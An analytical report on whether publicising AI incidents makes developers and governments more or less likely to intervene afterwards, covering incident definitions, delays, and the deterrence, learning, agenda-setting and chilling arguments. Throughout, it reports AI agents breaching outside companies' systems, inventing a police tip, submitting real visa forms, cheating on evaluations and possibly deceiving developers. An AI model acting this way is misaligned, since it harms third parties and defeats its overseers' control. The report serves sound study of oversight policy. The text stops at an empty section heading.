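# How public disclosure of AI incidents affects later safety interventions by developers and governments

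## What is disclosed, to whom, and what counts as an intervention

On 18 July 2026, an AI model built by the US company Anthropic made up a witness tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up in spam. Anthropic found the tip in September, told the police in October and then published a report, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Someone at Anthropic or a competitor will eventually find a similar event in the logs and have to decide whether to stop a system over it and whom to tell. Having seen this episode could make that person either more or less willing to act.

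Such episodes became frequent in 2026. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects cases from May to September in which AI agents under training or evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reached the systems of outside organisations. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act through tools, for instance by browsing websites or running code, with little human supervision. Publicity might affect later decisions in two opposing ways. Under deterrence, firms take more care because exposure and punishment would follow a failure. Under a chilling effect, people look for problems, record them, report them or act on them less because doing so may bring blame or liability. Both can happen at once, even inside one company, which is partly why the question needs careful definitions.

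### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Many writers use "incident" more loosely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025 and counted near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, also counts them. Its definition, as given in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so its totals include both incidents and near misses. Wei and Heim also distinguish incidents from "issues", which are flaws that exist before anything has gone wrong. For example, a gap in an agent's instructions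 is an issue, and a false tip that results from the gap is an incident.

On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines a narrower term, "SI control incident". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that an executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) In such an incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the scope of a task or keep humans in oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit. The actions may occur in development, evaluation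 or ordinary use, and they need not harm anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

The Philadelphia tip shows that applying these words takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic had told its model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out filling in forms. Even so, a rule against inventing evidence for the police is surely implicit in any such task. It is also debatable whether the action was "significant". Anthropic wrote that this and the other incidents it had identified had "minimal real-world impact", while the police said that they took it very seriously. On a fair reading the tip is a minor control incident, but a developer that preferred to record it as a near miss, or not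 at all, could argue for doing so.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act, so the definition excludes hijacked agents. If an attacker plants text that an agent reads and obeys (a prompt injection), or builds a hidden trigger into the model beforehand (a backdoor), the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. They explain that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. Writing in the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. An uninstructed agent that breaks into somebody's computers causes both kinds of incident, but one that sends unauthorised messages, moves money or operates machinery causes only a control incident. NIST staff had sketched a similar division in slides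 from May 2026, between attacks on AI and harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece of December 2026, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot, since the organisation on the receiving end sees an intrusion either way. He is right about the victim's position, but the distinction is still worth keeping for the study of later safety decisions. A hijacking points towards better defences against an attacker, while a control incident raises doubts about the model and its training, and those doubts lead a developer to consider a pause.

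### Who learns of an incident, and why

Disclosure is voluntary when a developer chooses it, no law requires it, and no one else has revealed the incident or is about to. It is legally required when a statute compels it, as California's does for some critical safety incidents at frontier developers. It is forced when a victim, journalist, researcher or insider has revealed the incident or is about to. Some cases fit more than one category. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, without knowing whose model was responsible. The incident was then public, but OpenAI could still choose whether to identify itself, which it did five days later.

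A developer can disclose an incident to the public, or privately to a regulator or other government body, other firms, or the victim. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes "information sharing", a continuing exchange for learning among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from "incident reporting", a formal notice to a designated authority. The October guidance likewise has separate practices for affected parties, government and the public. As The Vanguard USA summarises it, firms should meet their legal reporting duties, voluntarily share further details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible.

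The audience matters because each one can respond differently. A regulator may fine the firm, a victim may sue, and a competitor may fix the same flaw or exploit the firm's embarrassment. Publicity also brings in users, staff, investors and politicians. Wei and Heim point out that a reporting system built for learning and one built to hold firms accountable tend to need opposite designs, since a firm has little reason to report voluntarily if it expects to be fined for what it reports. A confidential report followed by a quiet fix is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the same fault becomes public.

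Information disclosed to one audience can also reach others. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October and met them the next day. It also notified the White House. The police then issued their own statement, which said that Anthropic still planned to publish its report, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic had come forward unprompted, but once it did, it shared control of the public account with the police, who had a complaint to make.

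### A scale of interventions

"Taking action" after an incident can mean anything from buying software to abandoning a product. The levels below differ mainly in how much they burden whoever acts and whether they stop a system or reduce its reach.

| Level | What it does | By a developer | By a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Adds scrutiny or advice; every system carries on | A new monitoring tool, a drill, an internal review | A hearing, voluntary guidance |
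| Targeted | Ends or narrows one activity at modest cost, or opens an inquiry with formal powers | Closing one test process, revoking an agent's credentials | A formal investigation |
| Decisive | Stops or limits a system at substantial cost | A training pause, a withdrawal, a cancelled release | A binding order |

A step's level depends on what it involves, not on what it is called. The agencies' guidance, in Green's summary, recommends shutting down the affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. That pause is targeted if it stops a few test agents for an afternoon. A pause in training a company's most capable models is decisive, because the company loses computing time and may fall behind competitors. Restrictions on access vary in the same way, from removing a feature that few customers use to withholding a flagship model from most of them. Wei and Heim list four things a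 government body may do with the reports it receives: share the information, disclose it, audit the firm or take regulatory action. Sharing and disclosure are procedural, and an audit is targeted. Regulatory action is decisive only when it requires someone to stop or limit a system.

Anthropic's response to the false tip was targeted. It ended the automated testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that it withdrew the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and few people would have expected it to do so over an unread tip in a spam folder. An intervention is contested if it is decisive and its justification is publicly disputed. Such cases matter separately because people may blame the person who ordered the stop for it, when they would otherwise have blamed the failure.

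### Three delays

Three intervals separate an event from its publication: the event to its detection, detection to notifying those affected, and notification to publication. In Philadelphia they lasted 72 days, nine days and a few days. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", which combines the first two intervals, but nearly all of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report.

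The distinction matters for the effect of publicity. A company that fears bad press can withhold what it knows, which lengthens the second and third intervals. To lengthen the first, it would have to do something less visible, such as never searching its logs. Detection can also be slow for innocent reasons. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic's first scan of its evaluation transcripts missed one of four incidents, and that OpenAI expected its review of agent logs to "take months to complete". Outsiders can hardly tell whether a firm is unable to find its incidents or prefers not to find them.

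Published figures are rarely labelled with the interval they measure. The TechRadar piece lists the 72 days in Philadelphia alongside 84 days for OpenAI to notify Australia of a breach and roughly four months for Google to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The first interval ends at detection, the second at notification and the third at confirmation, so the figures cannot be used to rank the three firms. Long delays matter in practice because organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to the same piece, and a victim who hears later than that may have no logs left to examine.

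### Why cause is hard to establish

Criminologists call unrecorded offences the "dark figure" of crime. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to AI incidents. They consider this gap a structural feature of the evidence, because the company that runs the agent also controls the logs, the labels and the timing. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two cases it reported. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public traces to move the earliest known activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

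*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it within scope. If half of all events passed each of these six filters (an invented figure), one in 64 would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking victims gets through most easily. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered accounts of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, met the same difficulty, since many people never post what they saw and professional developers are often bound by confidentiality. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the public one, but that nobody can work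 out how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data.

Estimates of the gap are therefore rough. The TechRadar article counts about 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the real number at more than 80 by its own tally. It does not explain its counting method, and a tally of documented cases would miss undocumented ones anyway.

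Even a complete list would not show whether disclosure caused the interventions. Suppose a developer publishes an incident in one month and pauses training in the next. Publicity may have caused the pause, but a severe incident is more likely both to reach the press and to alarm the engineers, so publicity and pauses would tend to occur together even if publicity had no effect. Intervention can also come before disclosure. Anthropic had closed the faulty testing process before it published anything about the false tip, and a firm may choose to publish because it has a remedy to announce, in which case the intervention explains the disclosure. Deterrence, if it works, is even harder to detect, because a firm that prevents an incident has none to disclose.

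Existing datasets do not solve this problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents and state that their sample contains only departures that someone observed and disclosed, with no cases in which an agent behaved properly under similar conditions. Richards and colleagues examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found 48, about 5 per cent, with a tagged public response from a developer, deployer or other party. They compared similar incidents with and without a response and found tentative signs that harmed organisations get more substantive answers than harmed individuals. However, all 962 incidents were already public, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of publicity, and what they count as a response may be only a blog post. Data on the costs of exposure are also largely missing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what listed companies told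 investors about such risks, could observe the disclosures but not the costs, and it excluded private firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

An informative comparison would start from incidents of similar severity at similar firms, some made public and others kept in a regulator's confidential files. It would then follow each firm to its next warning sign and record how far up the scale of interventions the firm went and how quickly. The reaction to the first incident is a poor substitute, since a firm facing public criticism may pause once for show and search its logs less afterwards. The data would also need to include contained cases. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied a rare example when it reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, but it had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary use. Where researchers cannot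 see confidential files, a new reporting law can help if it covers some firms and exempts similar ones. Such a law would probably lead the covered firms to find and report more incidents, which would raise the raw count by itself, so researchers would have to compare what firms did about incidents of a given severity.

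## The view that publicity makes later intervention more likely

Publicity could make intervention more likely through deterrence, learning, justification or agenda-setting. These mechanisms can work separately, and each implies something different about how a developer or government will treat its next warning sign. However, many people who have applied these arguments to AI were proposing reports to regulators and competitors rather than to the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models send information about risks and incidents to government bodies, other developers and independent experts, and details of training runs to governments alone. Such arguments support publicity only if the mechanism needs a public audience.

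### Deterrence

A developer in a scandal may lose customers, find it harder to recruit and face lawsuits in which its own account is evidence against it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may include what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Managers who expect these consequences have a reason to spend more on monitoring and to stop a system they doubt earlier.

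Kolt and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that a duty to report safety test results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, because outsiders could check firms' claims and less cautious firms would have a reason to invest more in safety. In a guide to incident reporting on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues make a stronger claim about publicity itself. They write that public disclosure forces designers to fix at least the continuing fault, and that developers who expect every incident to become public have more reason to avoid incidents. They argue for these effects but do not measure them.

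An example with invented figures shows how the mechanism would work. A manager sees a warning sign during a training run. Stopping the run would cost $10 million. Continuing carries a 10 per cent chance of an incident, which would cost the firm $5 million in direct damage and another $50 million if it became public. The manager puts the chance of it becoming public at 80 per cent. The expected cost of continuing is 0.1 × (5 + 0.8 × 50), or $4.5 million, so the run continues. A competitor then suffers a scandal, and the manager raises the estimated cost of publicity from $50 million to $150 million. The expected cost of continuing rises to 0.1 × (5 + 0.8 × 150), or $12.5 million, so stopping becomes cheaper.

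The same calculation shows the main weakness of deterrence, which is that a firm can also avoid exposure through concealment. Suppose the firm could cut the chance of exposure from 80 to 20 per cent by keeping fewer logs and telling fewer people. Before the competitor's scandal, this would have saved it an expected $3 million. Afterwards, it saves an expected $9 million and lowers the expected cost of continuing the run to $3.5 million, so the firm continues after all. Costlier scandals make both caution and secrecy more attractive, and the firm will choose whichever is cheaper.

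Supporters of deterrence can reply that secrets often come out and that a cover-up makes the eventual scandal worse. This reply is stronger when outsiders can see the incident. Hugging Face noticed and announced the July 2026 attack itself, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. But when an agent breaches its limits entirely within its developer's own computers, employees may be the only witnesses. Deterrence should therefore work better for incidents that affect outsiders than for those a developer could catch before they reach anyone else.

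Voluntary disclosure has a further problem. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote about the Hugging Face attack in the month it happened. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If so, a firm draws scrutiny for its candour as well as for its failure, and competitors who see this may learn to say less.

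If deterrence works, a firm that has been through a scandal should stop systems in response to weaker warnings than it did before, and so should competitors that watched. The change should be larger where outsiders are likely to notice a failure. A fall in the number of incidents that firms disclose would not show whether deterrence works, since firms could be either taking more care or hiding more incidents. Incidents that victims and independent testers find are better evidence. If a firm discloses fewer incidents while outsiders keep finding as many as before, it is probably hiding them.

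### Learning

A developer can also treat another firm's failure as a warning about its own systems. Leading developers have written policies that set precautions for particular dangerous abilities in a model. Kolt and colleagues expect firms to revise these policies when they hear of new risks elsewhere, so one firm's incident could lead a competitor to stop earlier. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model, told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website between May and August 2026. Other developers who read about this can check whether their own practice environments have the same fault and suspend those that do.

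Volunteers and contractors for the Partnership on AI, which founded the AI Incident Database, collected its first cases by hand. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote at length, Brundage and colleagues argue that developers tend to publicise their successes, giving the public, regulators and users a skewed picture of the risks that published case studies would correct. However, a firm that shares an incident bears the embarrassment alone while everyone else benefits, so firms left to themselves will share too little. Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity in which only developers who contribute information receive any. That rule depends on keeping the information within the group, because a competitor can read a public report without contributing.

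Under some proposals, an incident at one firm could lead directly to restrictions on others. Google DeepMind's *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) suggests that regulators could keep a list of high-risk or banned training methods and add to it after a sufficiently worrying report. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers be required to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident with a publicly released system. The agency would investigate the cause and could then require every relevant developer to make the same improvements. Ortega models this on American aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another makes rules afterwards.

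None of this strictly requires the public to know. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 96 per cent of 51 respondents agreed that developers of advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to appropriate state bodies and to each other, but the question did not cover telling the public. Stein-Perlman and colleagues also warn against circulating security threats widely before they are fixed.

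The best argument for public learning is that useful expertise is scattered. Arnold and Llerena describe how, after the Hugging Face attack, academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors analysed the published facts and raised questions that investigators would need to answer. Most of these people worked outside government, and a confidential report might never have reached them. But OpenAI's summary left out much of what they wanted to know, such as how secure the test environment was, how far the models differed from those already on sale and how much effort it took to regain control. Without such details, other developers cannot tell whether a similar incident is likely with their own systems.

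Learning could also make decisive interventions less frequent. Hoefer expects a large collection of reports to show which events look alarming in tests but rarely progress towards harm. A developer that knows this may stop one test where it would once have paused a whole training run. That might be a better decision, but a simple count of pauses would make it look as if publicity had made the firm less willing to act.

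If firms learn from each other's incidents, the second developer to meet a failure should stop it sooner than the first did. Its response to unfamiliar failures should hardly change, whereas deterrence would make it more careful about anything likely to cause a scandal. Detailed reports should have more effect than bare announcements, and sharing the same details confidentially should work nearly as well. If several firms repeated a failure months after one of them had published a full account of it, that would count against the learning argument.

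### Justification

A decision to stop an AI system is hard to defend because people can see the idle computers and the delayed product, but not the incident that would otherwise have happened. A public record of a similar failure gives a cautious executive or official evidence to cite.

Arnold and Llerena come closest to making this argument for AI. They write that real incidents offer a way to settle factual and political disagreements in a field where experts have not yet agreed on good practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already reported that models often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, but people had sometimes questioned earlier examples of cheating as contrived. The Hugging Face attack was harder to dismiss because it harmed a company that had no part in the test. An engineer who wanted stricter limits on such tests could make a much better case for them in August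 than in June.

Hoefer argues that a public record of incidents will help courts and policymakers distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. Once a type of failure is widely known, an executive who ignores the warning signs can no longer claim that nobody could have expected it, while one who acts on them can cite the record to justify the decision. This effect overlaps with deterrence, but it can also influence an executive who doesn't fear bad press and only needs to persuade a board.

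Ortega's proposal would give such a defence a formal basis. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose unacceptable risks, with evidence for each specific claim. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and an official who wanted to restrict the system could then cite that claim. The main audience would be the agency, but investors, staff and legislators would also need to see some of the evidence, because they can create difficulties for whoever orders a stop.

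A public record can also justify carrying on without intervention. A manager could cite Anthropic's mild verdict on the false Philadelphia tip as a precedent for treating the next incident lightly. The facts may also support more than one reading, so people who disagreed about the risk before an incident can go on disagreeing afterwards. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI's agents may have deceived their developer or may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and that the public accounts do not show whether the agents tried to hide what they did.

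If public records of incidents help people defend a stop, those who announce decisive interventions are likely to cite earlier incidents, especially to audiences that stand to lose money or influence. Stops that follow a well-documented precedent are also likely to meet less opposition than similar stops without one. Opposition is the better test, because a firm that pauses for other reasons can easily mention a recent scandal. If people dispute later interventions as often and as bitterly as they did before the record existed, the record probably does little to help justify them.

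### Agenda-setting

The agenda-setting argument is mainly about governments and comes from public policy research much older than the current debate about AI. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He divides policymaking into three streams: problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and politics, including who holds office and what they believe the public wants. Major change becomes possible when the three come together. Problems often need what Kingdon called "a little push" before officials notice them, and a crisis or disaster can provide it (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*).

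Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to test. His *After Disaster* examines the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, reproduce his definition of a "potential focusing event". The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must cause harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The actual or possible harm must affect an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland writes "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will change the agenda, and many disasters do not.

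Publicity is therefore part of the definition. An incident reported only in confidence to a regulator cannot be a focusing event, however serious it is, so agenda-setting depends more on public disclosure than learning does. The definition also covers incidents that hurt nobody, if they reveal a danger. The Hugging Face attack fits the definition fairly well, because it was sudden, it harmed an identifiable company, and the public and most officials presumably heard of it at the same time. It less clearly meets the requirement of rarity, since developers disclosed many incidents in the following months and people may have grown used to them.

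Findings conflict on how much repetition matters. DeLeo and colleagues report evidence that a single event tends not to create an opportunity for change and that experience of a problem has to build up first. A series of AI incidents might therefore lead to intervention when the first did not, even though each new one is less surprising. Intervention also depends on how severe the incidents are, which explanation people come to accept, and how government divides responsibility.

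Public attention alone is rarely enough to bring about an intervention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that someone may need to have prepared a solution in advance, because attention often moves to another problem before officials can work through the options from scratch. Most opportunities to act pass unused. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that they can pass before there is enough evidence for a workable solution, which is a particular danger in a field as new as AI safety.

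Someone must also promote the solution. Policy scholars call such people policy entrepreneurs, and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* describes them as energetic people who work with others in and around government to promote new policies. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) begins with a remark by an analyst in Kingdon's book, who compared them to surfers who have to be ready to paddle when the big wave arrives. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an advocate's view that policymakers often agree in principle and then do nothing, because most are waiting for a crisis to raise the issue and think it pointless to push before then.

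Opponents can organise as well. Birkland's article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) describes groups that try to expand an issue after an event and others that try to contain it. In one of DeLeo and colleagues' examples, the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In another, school shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem. Arnold and Llerena hope that future AI incidents will produce moments of political consensus. They may be right, but AI has well-funded companies and politicians on several sides, and each could instead use an incident to support the position it already holds.

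Policy proposals were already available by July 2026. Kolt and colleagues had published theirs in 2024 and Ortega his in 2025, and Arnold and Llerena recommended changes to existing state laws within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Most of these proposals concern reporting, investigation and information sharing, though Ortega also wants an agency that can coordinate emergency containment and order safety improvements. If governments choose from the available proposals, they are more likely to introduce new reporting duties and inquiries than to order that a system be stopped.

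Agenda-setting theory implies that governments will act fairly soon after a prominent incident, adopt measures somebody had already drafted, and do so mostly where organised advocates exist. The theory is hard to refute because it also allows for most opportunities to go unused, so one scandal without a new law would be little evidence against it. The evidence would be stronger if sudden, serious and widely known incidents repeatedly led to no more action than similar ones known only to regulators, even when a proposal and an advocate were ready. A new law is not proof of success either. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many laws passed after disasters merely put more money into existing programmes. The bills that legislators introduced after July 2026 are therefore weak evidence until it is clear what they would require anyone to do.

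## The views that publicity deters intervention or changes little

Some people argue that publicity makes later interventions less likely. A company that has seen others punished for candour, they say, will record fewer problems and look for fewer, so it will have less evidence when it must decide whether to stop a system. Others doubt that publicity matters much either way, because everyone can hear about an incident and still have the same reasons to carry on.

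### How a candid record becomes a liability

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would eventually share their own cases. This has not happened as he hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes this largely to the law of damages. Plaintiffs must show harm to sue for damages, and AI incident records document harms. Courts can also make a company give its internal records to the other side in a lawsuit, through a process called discovery. Detailed explanations of what caused an incident are the most useful records for engineers, but they would also help plaintiffs, so the firms best placed to understand AI failures have the most reason not to document them. Powerful companies will also resist any government collection of data that could increase their liabilities.

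McGregor is writing about records, but publicity starts the process and spreads it to other companies. After an incident becomes public, people sue, and their lawyers obtain internal documents and win. Lawyers at other companies notice, take charge of investigations, tell investigators to write less, and discourage studies that might produce embarrassing results. When the next warning sign appears, the person who could stop the system has no written findings to act on. The evidence for these steps is uneven.

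McGregor's main example of the legal danger is a verdict from Los Angeles in March 2026. A jury ordered Meta and Google's YouTube to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was 11. Half of the sum was punitive damages, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). McGregor reads the verdict as a sign that product liability law is reaching software, but the jury's findings were of negligence and failure to warn. Jurors answered yes to every question on both by ten votes to two, Good Morning America reported. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial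 on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta has said it expects to win on appeal.

What the companies knew mattered in the case. In his closing argument, the plaintiff's lawyer used internal documents to argue that senior staff knew about the harm. The judge upheld the punitive damages against Meta because of its "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a firm on the winning side. Conscious disregard is harder to prove if a company never studied the danger. However, neither company was on trial for reporting an incident, and some of the most damaging documents had little to do with safety research. One Meta document read, "If we wanna win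 big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

Companies could therefore draw two conflicting lessons from the verdict. They could tell the public what they know, or take care not to find out. The judge also found that Meta "never provided adequate warnings", so the company was paying partly for its failure to warn people. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate case for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. In both cases, Meta's legal risk came from knowing something and not telling the public. The chilling argument holds only if companies choose not to find out, and the verdict alone doesn't show that they will.

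AI developers have at least as much to fear from such lawsuits. *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, predicts that plaintiffs will bring similar claims against AI companies over design and missing warnings, and that Section 230 will protect those companies less because their models generate the harmful output themselves. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that the insurer Nippon Life will use the same strategy against OpenAI in a case about the unauthorised practice of law.

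### What happens when lawyers run the investigation

The best evidence about the next steps comes from cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After an attack, a company's outside lawyers often hire the technical investigators, hoping that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications about legal advice confidential, will cover the investigators' work. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a written final report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5 per cent of the time, because it would have to list every mistake.

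Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after a 2020 court ruling involving the bank Capital One made them doubt that they could keep written incident reports confidential. One estimated that 75 per cent of cases had produced a written report before the ruling and that at least 75 per cent did not afterwards. This comes close to testing the argument that publicity has a chilling effect, because lawyers wrote less after the legal risk rose. However, the estimate is one person's recollection, and Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it.

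Some lawyers were especially reluctant to ask for a report when the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so the worst failures may be the least documented. Several also kept recommendations out of writing. If an investigator listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a plaintiff could later point to the other six. Investigators said that technical staff then struggled to get money from senior managers because they had no written advice from an outside expert. An engineer who wanted to halt a training run would have the same difficulty without such advice, and the request would be much more expensive.

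The effect could be stronger among AI developers than among these companies, because a company whose own agent broke into someone else's computers probably has more to hide than one that suffered a break-in. It could also be weaker, because the people who train a model need to know how it behaves, and lawyers cannot easily keep that from them. Lawyers can more easily suppress written accounts for executives, the board or other firms.

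The evidence that companies avoid looking for problems is weaker. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed considered this danger more theoretical than real, because preventing an attack matters far more to a company than keeping a few documents out of court. But some lawyers said they tried to prevent or tone down security assessments that would make a client look bad.

Meta may be an example of a company that stopped looking for harms after publicity. In 2021, a former employee leaked some of its internal research and Congress began asking questions. According to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), current and former employees alleged to Congress in September 2025 that Meta then had lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research on harm to children in virtual reality. The Federalist's *Meta Muzzled Child Safety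 Findings On Virtual Reality Platforms, Researchers Tell Congress* (2025) quotes testimony that the number of children who had suffered such harm was unknown because "Meta would not allow me to conduct this research".

Courts have disagreed about related documents. A judge in Washington, D.C. found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research in order to reduce the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine and appropriate conversations between lawyers and their client, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reported. In July 2026 an appeals court declined to overturn the ruling, holding only that the judge had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's side. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In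 Discovery Row*, reported that a federal judge in California had declined to rule that certain Meta documents had lost privilege by furthering a crime or fraud. If the employees are right, a forced disclosure led to less research, which is consistent with the chilling argument. A company that chose to publish an incident might not react in the same way.

### Fear of punishment or shutdown

Companies may also fear what a government will do with a report. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, commented on OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in Buie-Moltz's article *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. He said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities "for fear that reporting them would automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns". He wants policy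 to encourage as much rapid disclosure as possible, and he objects to rules under which reporting itself triggers a penalty.

In July 2026, a developer could reasonably worry that it would lose control of its product if it reported an incident. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency authority over certain powerful AI systems. A company with this worry has a motive to record a borderline event as a near miss. It would then have no official incident to investigate, and its managers would have less reason to intervene.

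Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, compares the problem to product recalls. Companies sometimes discover defects that neither customers nor regulators can see, so they need both a reason to come forward, such as a safe harbour, and credible consequences if they fail to act. The comparison suggests that the chilling effect depends on what a government punishes, because penalties for concealment encourage reporting and penalties for every reported incident discourage it.

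Some commentators think legal risk already encourages companies to be careful. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to record their test results because the records are "a crucial defense" in a lawsuit or investigation. Two days after the Los Angeles verdict, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported that companies were giving children's safety more attention, though it was too early to show lasting change. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers were more willing to commission a report when an attack had succeeded despite good security. Because records protect only companies that behaved well and can be used against the others, the chilling effect should be strongest at the firms whose failures others most need to understand.

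Insurers could also push companies to write down more of their findings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A company would then lose money by not writing up its findings.

If the chilling argument is right, companies that watch a competitor suffer for its candour should publish shorter accounts, commission fewer internal studies and take longer to detect their own incidents. Outsiders should discover a growing share of the incidents that become known. A company might still act quickly when a victim has noticed a problem, but it would stop fewer systems over warnings that appear only in its own logs. Deterrence, by contrast, should make it at least as careful about those warnings as before. A fall in written incident reports would not be enough to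 show which argument is right, because McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new liability. A company that followed this advice could learn a great deal from incidents while leaving few documents that describe harm.

### The asymmetry of blame

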